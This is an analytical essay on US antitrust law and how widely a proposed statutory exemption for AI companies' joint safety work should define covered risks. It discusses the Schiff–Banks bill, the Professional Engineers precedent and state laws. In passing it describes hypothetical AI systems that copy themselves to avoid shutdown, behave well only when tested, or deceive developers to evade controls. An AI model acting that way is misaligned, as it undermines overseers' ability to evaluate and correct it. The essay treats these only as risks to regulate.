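# How Broadly a Statute Should Define "AI Safety" for Antitrust Protection

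## What an antitrust exemption does and why its definition matters

Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competing firms, on the view that customers do better when firms compete. An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule that exempts conduct from that law if it meets set conditions. The US Congress has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers, railways and newspapers for some of their dealings. AI companies now want one for joint work on safety, and Congress would have to decide what "safety" includes.

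Suppose two AI companies each discover that their newest model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they agree to hold both models back until they fix the problem. Two other companies agree on which claims about voting their chatbots will decline to repeat and which pictures of candidates they will decline to make. All four companies would describe their agreements as safety work. If Congress exempted agreements "for AI safety" without defining the term, a judge would have to decide whether the exemption covered only the weapons agreement or the election agreement as well.

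### How courts judge agreements between competitors

The U.S. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Section 1 makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Read literally, this would outlaw most commerce, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts have therefore interpreted the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. They drew on *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case in which the seller of a bakery had promised the buyer not to compete in the same area for a limited time. The court enforced the promise because bakeries are easier to sell when sellers can make such promises, and the loss of competition was small and temporary.

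American courts now use two methods to judge agreements under antitrust law. For agreements that almost always damage competition, such as price-fixing, they apply the per se rule, under which the agreement is illegal regardless of its effects or the reasons for it. For most others they apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Other kinds of benefits, including safety, do not count.

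The weapons agreement may well be illegal under the per se rule. It is an agreement among rivals to produce less, which lawyers call an output restriction and treat as a classic violation, like price-fixing. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this rule to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. There is no agreement and little legal risk if each company decides alone whether to stop, but per se treatment becomes a serious possibility if the companies sign a pact. A version in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend, though one firm's failed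 test would still keep another firm's product off the market. A plaintiff trying to prove an illegal agreement would use the same commitments, notices, verification and penalties for defectors that would make a pause hold.

The election agreement limits competition too, since customers may well choose between chatbots partly on what the chatbots will discuss. But each company would still sell its products at prices it sets itself, and a court would be more likely to use the rule of reason. That could change if the companies also agreed to enforce their election rules by cutting off any app maker that declined to adopt them. That would be a group boycott, an agreement among firms not to deal with a particular supplier, customer or rival. Courts have held some boycotts illegal per se, mainly where powerful firms cut a rival off from something it needs to compete, and have judged others under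 the rule of reason. The social media company X relied on a boycott theory when it sued over the advertisers' coalition GARM.

The weapons agreement is probably more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge than the other, though many more people would want it to survive one. Courts classify agreements by how they limit competition and give almost no weight to the size of the danger the parties hoped to avert. A statute that protected agreements according to the risks they address would add a test that ordinary antitrust analysis lacks.

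### Who can sue

The Justice Department can sue to stop an illegal agreement or prosecute it as a crime. The maximum criminal fine is $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, brings civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law and their own states' antitrust statutes, even if the federal agencies decide not to challenge an agreement.

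Private parties can also sue. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Customers can combine their claims in a class action, so losses of a few dollars per subscriber can add up to a very large claim.

The AI companies already face such a case. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay six days earlier urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies had agreed the same day.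 The subscribers contend that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less.

The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. An obvious difficulty for them is showing that an essay and three public replies amount to an agreement. Still, the case shows how little protection careful language gives. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including both of these.

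### Why public safety is a weak defense

A company in this position would want to argue that the agreement kept people safe. The leading authority against that argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price for a job. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

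The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society answered that price competition in its field would endanger the public, because the lowest bidder would skimp on design and the structures would be unsafe. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle whether the trial court should have examined the claim.

The Court held that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress settled whether competition is good for the public in a given industry when it passed the Sherman Act. The society's defense also undermined itself, because a ban on bidding could prevent corner-cutting only by keeping fees up. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous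 products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because so many products can hurt people if they are made badly, including cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts. An AI model would fit fairly easily on that list.

The decision's reach is open to some argument. The Supreme Court noted that lower courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, provided the limits did not harm competition and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public. Two AI companies that test each other's models, or warn each other about a flaw, are therefore in a much better position than two that agree to withhold a product. Only five justices joined the part of the opinion on the rule of reason. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in a concurrence that the Court did not need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count for the professions. Felstead thinks a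 court might be more lenient with AI developers than with engineers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developers.

Few company lawyers would rely much on that. *Professional Engineers* still shapes professional opinion. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI, and one objected that the decision arguably bars judges and agencies from trading off competition against safety at all. But the Court wrote that an industry that believes competition works badly in its own case should take that argument to Congress, where it "may justify an exemption from the statute".

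### What a statute adds to agency guidance

A simpler remedy would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to announce which kinds of cooperation they will not challenge. In April 2000, they issued guidelines for competitors in general that explained how they judged joint projects. The guidelines also set out "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

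Ferguson now chairs the commission. On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and took comments until 24 April. Several commenters raised AI. Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* for safe harbors covering safety tests, security weaknesses, privacy tools and measures to stop models from producing "dangerous content". He did not define "dangerous content", which could easily cover anything from bomb recipes to election rumors.

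The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the new ones should address. No replacement had appeared by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether AI companies would like one. Ferguson has blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment", but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that he also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

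Companies can also ask the government to review a specific plan, through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Both often take months, which is a long time if the plan is meant to address a flaw that attackers could find next week.

Even generous guidance would tell companies only how two federal agencies intend to use their discretion. It would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. The article's writers have a stake in the matter, having developed a proposal for AI legislation of this kind. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the next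 year, under which such sharing does not violate the antitrust laws. The article concedes that the act may not have greatly changed what companies could lawfully do, but the act made them more certain of it.

An exemption would change the law more for a joint pause than for sharing warnings. Sharing a warning was probably lawful before 2015, but an agreement to withhold a product may well be illegal today, and only a statute could make it lawful. Existing statutes do not go that far. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Under a full exemption, a company that shows its conduct falls within the statute's terms defeats the claim, and the judge never weighs harms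 and benefits.

Those terms have to be exact, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The leading case is Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co. (1979). Congress had exempted "the business of insurance", and an insurer argued that this covered its agreements with pharmacies on the price of drugs for policyholders. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the agreements were arrangements for buying goods and the exemption did not extend to everything an insurance company does.

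Judges are just as reluctant to infer an exemption that Congress did not write. In *Professional Engineers*, the society pointed out that federal law required the government to hire engineers in much the same way, without competitive bidding. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this law did not even purport to exempt engineers from antitrust law. One purchaser's freedom to ignore price does not entitle sellers to make that choice for every other purchaser.

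Courts would read an AI statute that protected "safety" without defining it in the same narrow way. A court might well find that the word covers the weapons agreement but not the election agreement. No company could count on that before being sued, however, and cautious lawyers would advise against both agreements. A long list of protected purposes would remove much of the doubt, but it would also shield agreements that Congress may not have had in mind.

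### Four positions on scope

The companies have not settled on one request. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver. In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

Outside the companies, the narrowest proposals, including Felstead's, would protect good-faith work to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps to build weapons or escapes human control. The Schiff–Banks bill, which reached Congress in July 2026, would add threats to national security, including distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one) by China and other named countries. A wide definition would also cover everyday harms, such as misleading content and biased answers, and would protect the election agreement.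 Opponents of any exemption would leave both agreements to ordinary antitrust law. Among them are Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

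## What the Schiff–Banks bill of July 2026 would cover

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, are behind the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would exempt two activities from antitrust law when companies use them against a "covered artificial intelligence security risk": sharing information or assistance, and agreeing to delay or limit AI. It defines that term with a list of six items, which no agency could expand. The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the bill, and the word "safety" occurs only once, in a phrase about public health.

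The bill applies to AI of any size, although its long title mentions "frontier model risks". It uses a general definition of AI from a 2019 defense statute and sets no minimum for computing power or capability. Companies would not have to wait for harm to occur, because the bill covers AI's "potential" to cause each problem.

### The six risks

| Clause | Risk | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|
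| 6(A) | A covered nation steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI | It must pose "a significant threat to the national security" |
| 6(B) | AI helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | The help must be substantial; the weapon can be of any size |
| 6(C) | AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it | A significant impact on security, or on national public health or safety, must be reasonably likely |
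| 6(D) | AI reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down | The reduction must be substantial; no harm need follow |
| 6(E) | AI improves AI autonomously | It must create a substantial risk of a consequence in A to D |
| 6(F) | AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access | The access must create a substantial risk of a consequence in A to E, or else serve a covered nation, in which case there is no threshold |

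Existing law supplies the meaning of "covered nation", and Just Security lists the four countries: China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Clause 6(A) covers much more than theft. It applies even when a covered nation trains a threatening model entirely by itself, so American companies could pool what they know about a secret Chinese military project. But the threat to national security must be significant, and the companies would probably have to prove that it is if someone sued them.

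Clause 6(F) is easier to satisfy. The bill defines unauthorized access to include "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill" a model's capabilities. If a distillation campaign benefits a covered nation, or an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, 6(F)(ii) applies however small the threat. It would also cover a Chinese state-owned travel agency that used a stolen chatbot password to write its brochures. The clause may be harder to apply to a private Chinese AI lab, because the companies would have to show that the Chinese state directs the lab or benefits from the access.

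The low bar makes sense for sharing warnings, because an engineer who spots thousands of suspicious accounts may not know at first who runs them or why they want the answers. But the same definition governs agreements to hold products back, and almost any online AI service could be misused in some way that would benefit one of the four governments. Read literally, 6(F)(ii) would let companies cite a covered risk to delay nearly any model. The main remaining limit would be the requirement that the companies act for the right purpose.

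The weapons clause has a smaller gap of the same kind. The bill does not define "offensive cyber weapon" or set a minimum for the damage, so the clause might cover a program that breaks into one firm's email as well as a nerve agent. Clause 6(C), on infrastructure, has the most complete test of the six because it requires a disruption with a likely and significant consequence. However, it refers to "security" rather than "national security".

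### How far the oversight clause could stretch

Clause 6(D) addresses AI systems that escape human control, a central worry in AI safety research. It covers AI that substantially reduces people's ability to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" it, if they have the authority or responsibility to do so. They can include developers, owners, users, auditors and government agencies. The clause lists deceptive and evasive behavior only as an example, so a company could invoke the clause even if the AI did not behave this way.

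A model that copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown obviously qualifies. So, probably, does a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because an evaluator can no longer evaluate it properly. Other cases are less clear:

- **Published models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and cannot switch off the copies that other people download. Companies that sell access to closed models could agree never to publish weights and call this a way to preserve control. The agreement would also spare them some free competition. A plaintiff would answer that the clause covers what AI does to reduce oversight, whereas publication is a human decision. The companies would point out that the definition expressly includes risks that arise during "release".
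- **Content rules.** A chatbot that ignores its developer's rules on election claims has, in a sense, reduced the developer's ability to control it. A judge would probably reject this argument. "Control" stands in a list next to "contain", "disable" and "terminate", which suggests control over the system as a whole and not over individual answers. The courts' habit of reading exemptions narrowly points the same way.

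The sponsors describe something narrower than the clause. The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) refers to "loss of operational control over advanced AI systems", but the clause requires neither a loss of control nor an advanced system. Congress could bring the clause closer to that description by requiring a likely serious consequence, as the infrastructure clause does. However, that requirement could exclude a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory, because it has harmed nobody yet, even though engineers at other companies would want to hear about it at that stage.

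Any change to 6(D) would also affect 6(E), the clause on autonomous improvement. Under 6(E), AI that improves AI is a covered risk if it creates a substantial risk of a consequence listed in the earlier clauses, including the reduced oversight in 6(D). Two companies could therefore agree to limit the use of AI in their own research because it was reducing human oversight, without linking the problem to a weapon or a foreign government.

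### What the list leaves out

None of the six items mentions content moderation, bias, elections or child protection. The weapons agreement described earlier fits 6(B) easily. The election agreement fits none of the items, except through the strained argument about control. Companies that exchanged fingerprints of AI-made child abuse images would also gain nothing from the bill. Their exchange would stay under ordinary antitrust law, where sharing of this kind is already fairly safe.

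The bill can cover some of this material when a foreign country is involved. Suppose Russian intelligence uses an American image generator to fake pictures of a candidate. Russia is a covered nation, the bill does not define "weaponized", and a campaign against a national election could well pose a significant threat to national security. AI companies that shared details of the accounts involved would have a good claim to protection under 6(A). They would have no such claim if an American campaign consultant made the same pictures. Russia's involvement also would not protect an agreement to refuse such pictures to everyone, since much of that agreement would have nothing to do with Russia.

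### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

The bill first protects, in section 3(a)(1), providing or exchanging "information or assistance" about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one company could lend another its engineers or a tool for detecting distillation. Schiff and Banks took this approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As with that law, the main benefit would be legal certainty.

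Section 3(a)(2) protects agreements to delay or otherwise limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, which covers a joint pause at any stage of a model's life. The bill doesn't limit how long a pause may last or how much of the market the participants may control. Just Security gives two examples of agreements that companies might want. In one, they all show unreleased models to the government for longer than the 30 days that a recent executive order requests, so that no company falls behind by waiting. In the other, they all restrict new models to trusted partners at first, because a foreign lab that wants to distill a powerful model needs access to only one.

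The bill also lists forbidden conduct: price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting and exchanging price or cost information. The list limits only section 3(a)(1). This restriction looks deliberate, since two earlier drafts have it too. Applying the list to joint pauses, which courts may treat like price-fixing, might have cancelled the protection the sponsors meant to give.

The omission matters little for ordinary price-fixing. An agreement on what to charge for a subscription does not delay or limit AI, so section 3(a)(2) would not cover it. The omission matters more for boycotts, because the bill does not specify whose AI the parties may limit. If three cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to a developer that refused to join a pause, they would be limiting the "training" of AI. The exemption would appear to protect this group boycott if the companies could prove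 that their purpose was to reduce a covered risk. It might protect market division in a similar way. One company could agree to stay out of AI for biology while its rival stayed out of AI for cybersecurity, and each promise would limit "development".

A court might avoid these results by holding that companies may limit only their own products. But the text does not require that reading, and some supporters of a pause might not want it, because a pause fails if one capable developer can ignore it. To protect joint pauses but not the punishment of outsiders, Congress would need to add a sentence saying so.

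The sponsors' summaries do not mention the gap. The Office of Senator Jim Banks claims that the bill "explicitly prohibits" boycotts and price-fixing, although the sentence ends by referring to conduct "unrelated to legitimate AI security", which may qualify the claim. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists the same practices as unprotected with no such qualification. It also says the Justice Department would receive notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

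The same conditions apply to all six risks. Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other ends, and they bear the burden of proving this and their good faith. A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls against using it for anything else. Before a joint delay or limit begins, the parties must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that specifies the risk and the restriction. The department does not have to approve the plan, and the notice is not made public.

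### How the drafts changed

The bill grew out of two attempts to amend the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wrote the first version, dated 18 June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July, Schiff and Banks offered a similar Senate amendment, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. They introduced the separate bill ten days later.

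The definition of covered risks changed only modestly over those five weeks. The sponsors dropped "national economic security" from the infrastructure clause, which removed one possible way to protect agreements about economic disruption. For autonomous improvement, they raised the test from a "reasonable" risk to a "substantial" one. They also added the word "distilled" and moved the clause on covered nations from fifth place to first. The move was symbolic but also had a legal effect, because the clause on autonomous improvement, which in the amendments referred back only to weapons, infrastructure and oversight, also refers back to threats from covered nations in the bill.

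The bill expands the protected conduct far more. Both amendments covered only the exchange of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI. A court reading that language narrowly could have protected the companies' discussion of a pause but still found the pause itself illegal. The bill removes that doubt by letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements".

The government's power to intervene shrank over the same period. Under Latta's amendment, companies would have had to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC, and would have lost their protection if either agency found that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate amendment left out the FTC, and the bill dropped the test of unreasonable conduct. If companies prove their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction only by showing that their agreement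 is likely to increase covered risks overall. Serious damage to competition would not be enough. This makes the definition more important than it was in June, since officials would no longer have a general power to stop harmful agreements that fall within it.

### The sponsors' reasons and the state of both efforts

Schiff and Banks have presented the bill mainly as a defense against China. Banks accused "Communist China" of working every day to steal American technology. Schiff warned of foreign adversaries who steal American advances and turn them into weapons, and he offered more information-sharing among AI labs as the remedy. The press release from Banks's office cites reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract answers from American models. It does not mention that the bill would let companies agree to delay their own products, which is its largest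 change to antitrust law.

The same release quotes supporters with different concerns, including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that stressed Chinese espionage, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risks. Google is the only leading AI developer among them, and its representative welcomed the chance to work together on standards and benchmarks. Covering both loss of control and Chinese theft makes it easier to keep this coalition together, which may be why the bill includes both without ranking them.

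Adding the exemption to the defense bill looked promising for a time. The Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", which kept it available without adopting it. An article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted on 15 July describes a package of agreed changes to the bill that contained three other AI measures. Democrats had voted the day before against opening debate because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests they did not keep it.

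By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A month later, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass the bill without measures that would hurt the AI chip industry. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and it is unclear whether the final text will include an antitrust exemption.

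The separate bill has moved less. The House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has nine sponsors, six of them Republicans. It went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither committee appears to have acted by early December 2026. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

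## The case for covering only catastrophic risks

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues for a narrow exemption. Felstead separates the possible harms of AI into three groups: lost jobs; ethical problems, such as biased government decisions and mass surveillance; and dangers from misuse, security failures and loss of control. Felstead calls the last group "catastrophic risk" and bases the case for cooperation between rivals on it alone.

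Felstead would protect warnings more generously than pauses. For warnings, Felstead uses the 2015 cybersecurity law as a model and endorses a May 2025 draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, the group behind the Just Security article. The draft would have exempted exchanges of information or assistance about a "frontier model risk". For pauses, Felstead would loosen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's exclusion of agreements that restrict output. Companies could agree to stop work only in response to "specific, narrowly-defined safety triggers", such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

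The amendment might not be enough to protect an agreement to pause, because the act guarantees only that courts will apply the rule of reason. The agreement would no longer be automatically illegal, but companies could still lose in court unless Congress also let judges count safety as a benefit.

The Law Reform Institute has since come to support a wider list. It advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and supports the bill, which covers six risks, including threats from foreign governments. Its writers still want a closed list, and they argue in Just Security that the list and the bill's conditions together make abuse "highly unlikely".

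Several comments to the Justice Department and FTC's inquiry (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026) propose a different limit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wants a safe harbor that covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model drift (changes in a model's behavior over time). Hallucinations rarely kill anyone, but the institute would limit what companies may do rather than require that the harm be severe. It quotes Alden Abbott's proposal to exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". Under that test, two companies could work together to reduce false answers about voting, but their agreement to withhold a model that helps with biological weapons would probably get no protection. Felstead would protect the agreement to withhold the model but not the work on voting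 answers.

Other commenters would take the companies' size into account. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), asks for safe harbors that depend on the kind of collaboration and on market power. The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE (2026), proposes a safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. Felstead had already warned that market-share limits would probably not help the leading AI developers. Such a rule would allow small companies to agree to a pause, but a pause among only small companies would be nearly useless.

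### Why treat catastrophes differently

Competition protects people who can take their business elsewhere. A subscriber who finds a chatbot careless can switch to another, but someone who dies in an epidemic started with a chatbot's help may never have used one. This argument would not necessarily win in court, because a bridge collapse can also harm people who never hired an engineer, and the engineers still lost their antitrust case. The argument is better suited to Congress, which can decide that customers' choices are a poor safeguard against this kind of harm.

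One careful company can't do much alone. If it withholds a dangerous model while its rivals sell theirs, a would-be attacker can buy from them instead. Anthropic has acknowledged that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident the others would follow. An agreement among a few companies can fail in the same way. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

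The argument so far would justify the election agreement just as well. A fake video of a candidate harms voters who never touched the software that made it, and a campaign consultant can try another image generator if one refuses. The case for stopping at catastrophes therefore depends heavily on the further claim that people broadly agree these events are harms. Almost nobody defends a nerve agent attack, but many people disagree about which statements on voting are false, and some want to hear the statements that the companies would suppress. If Congress exempted such an agreement, it would let a few competing companies settle a political argument for most of their customers at once.

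State legislation offers some evidence of this consensus. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, and all three concentrate on the most severe harms, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An earlier, stricter version of California's bill passed one committee by ten votes to none (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). But the three laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. A legislator can vote for that and still doubt that catastrophe is likely, or that rivals should be allowed to hold back products to prevent it. Similarly, the subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown pact presumably oppose biological weapons, but they still object to the pact.

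A closed list is supposed to stop companies from stretching the exemption beyond the listed harms. A company could describe almost any agreement as "safety" work, but if the statute instead listed work against biological weapons, the company would have to show a connection to those weapons, and a judge could check it. Courts also tend to read exemptions narrowly, which would reinforce the limit.

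How well a statutory list of catastrophic risks works depends on its items. Felstead's own account of catastrophic risk begins with a model's vulnerability to jailbreaking, or being tricked into breaking its rules. A jailbreak can produce anything from instructions for a nerve agent to an insulting joke about a senator. If Congress copied that item into a statute without specifying what the jailbreak must lead to, it would protect a good deal of ordinary content moderation as work on catastrophic risk.

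### Thresholds and lists of hazards

Legislators have two main ways to confine a definition to catastrophes. They can set a numerical threshold for harm from any cause, or they can list the hazards that count, regardless of how much harm results. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses both.

Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people". Property damage of "more than one billion dollars" also qualifies. Either result must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

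- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps a poisoner injure five people with a chemical weapon does something on the list, but the harm is below the threshold. A model that gives bad advice to thousands of investors might cost them $2 billion, but giving bad financial advice is not on the list. The election agreement would fail even if a fake video set off a riot that killed 60 people, because the model would have done none of the three things.

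The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* loses this structure by presenting the casualty figure and the three hazards as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, any model that evaded a user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if nobody was harmed. An antitrust exemption drafted that way would be far wider than the California law.

Illinois considered a similar definition for limiting liability rather than for antitrust protection. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). A harm qualifies only if "100 or more people" die or are seriously injured,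 or if property damage reaches "at least $1,000,000,000". The definition has no separate item for a model that escapes control.

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 3444 | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety plans and incident reports | Protection from liability | Antitrust exemption |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | No figure |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | No figure |
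| Hazards | Weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes without human oversight; evading control | Weapons; crimes without human intervention | Six covered risks |
| Status | Law since September 2025 | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee since May 2026 | In committee |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025. When it was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum found its liability standard narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That would be a demanding test for an antitrust exemption. Companies would have an excellent reason to discuss a one-in-a-hundred chance of an engineered epidemic, even though the epidemic would not be probable. Illinois later passed SB 315, which mirrors the California and New York acts, according to Capitol News Illinois.

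### Using a liability threshold before anyone is hurt

A casualty threshold suits a court judging a past disaster, because the court can count the victims. SB 3444 uses its threshold this way. California's definition covers the risk of future harm, but developers there mainly have to write a plan for managing such risks, and they rarely have to prove that a particular model might hurt 51 people rather than 49.

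Companies that relied on an antitrust exemption might have to prove that a risk was large enough to qualify. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model can correct someone's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, and wants to know whether a rival's model does the same. Nobody can say whether the resulting attack would injure 30 people or 30,000. If the exemption required a risk to more than 50 people, and the companies bore the burden of proof, as they would under the Schiff–Banks bill, a cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to wait. That would defeat the exemption's main purpose, which is to let people share warnings quickly.

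The figures are also somewhat arbitrary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed an earlier draft of SB 53 that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the legislature later halved the number. In Illinois, SB 3444 used 100, while another bill in the same session used California's 50. An arbitrary cutoff is tolerable in a reporting law, where any reasonable number will do, but it is more awkward if the number decides whether a company owes triple damages.

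Some of the smaller qualifications in California's law would also fit an exemption badly. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It excludes deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it, so that developers don't have to report every successful experiment. But those experiments are what safety researchers at rival companies most want to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why they tested only models they had already released. An exemption that copied California's wording on incidents would not protect the same tests on unreleased models.

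SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. That exclusion is fair to a developer facing a penalty, but two companies trying to decide whether a model's answer is dangerous may need to talk before they know whether the information in it is already public.

Supporters of a narrow exemption can answer most of these objections by dropping the casualty threshold and keeping the list. The Schiff–Banks bill does this, but it therefore covers small weapons as well. Congress could also apply a casualty threshold only to joint pauses, since a pause takes a product away from customers and companies usually have more time to gather evidence for a pause than for a warning.

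### Defining loss of control

Loss of control is much harder to define than a weapon, so including it makes a list of covered risks less precise. California's phrase in SB 53, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", could describe a model that copies itself to a stranger's server or a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. This ambiguity matters little in SB 53, because the chatbot wouldn't meet the law's threshold of 50 casualties. If Congress used the phrase in an antitrust exemption without that threshold, companies could invoke the exemption for almost any product that fails to follow instructions.

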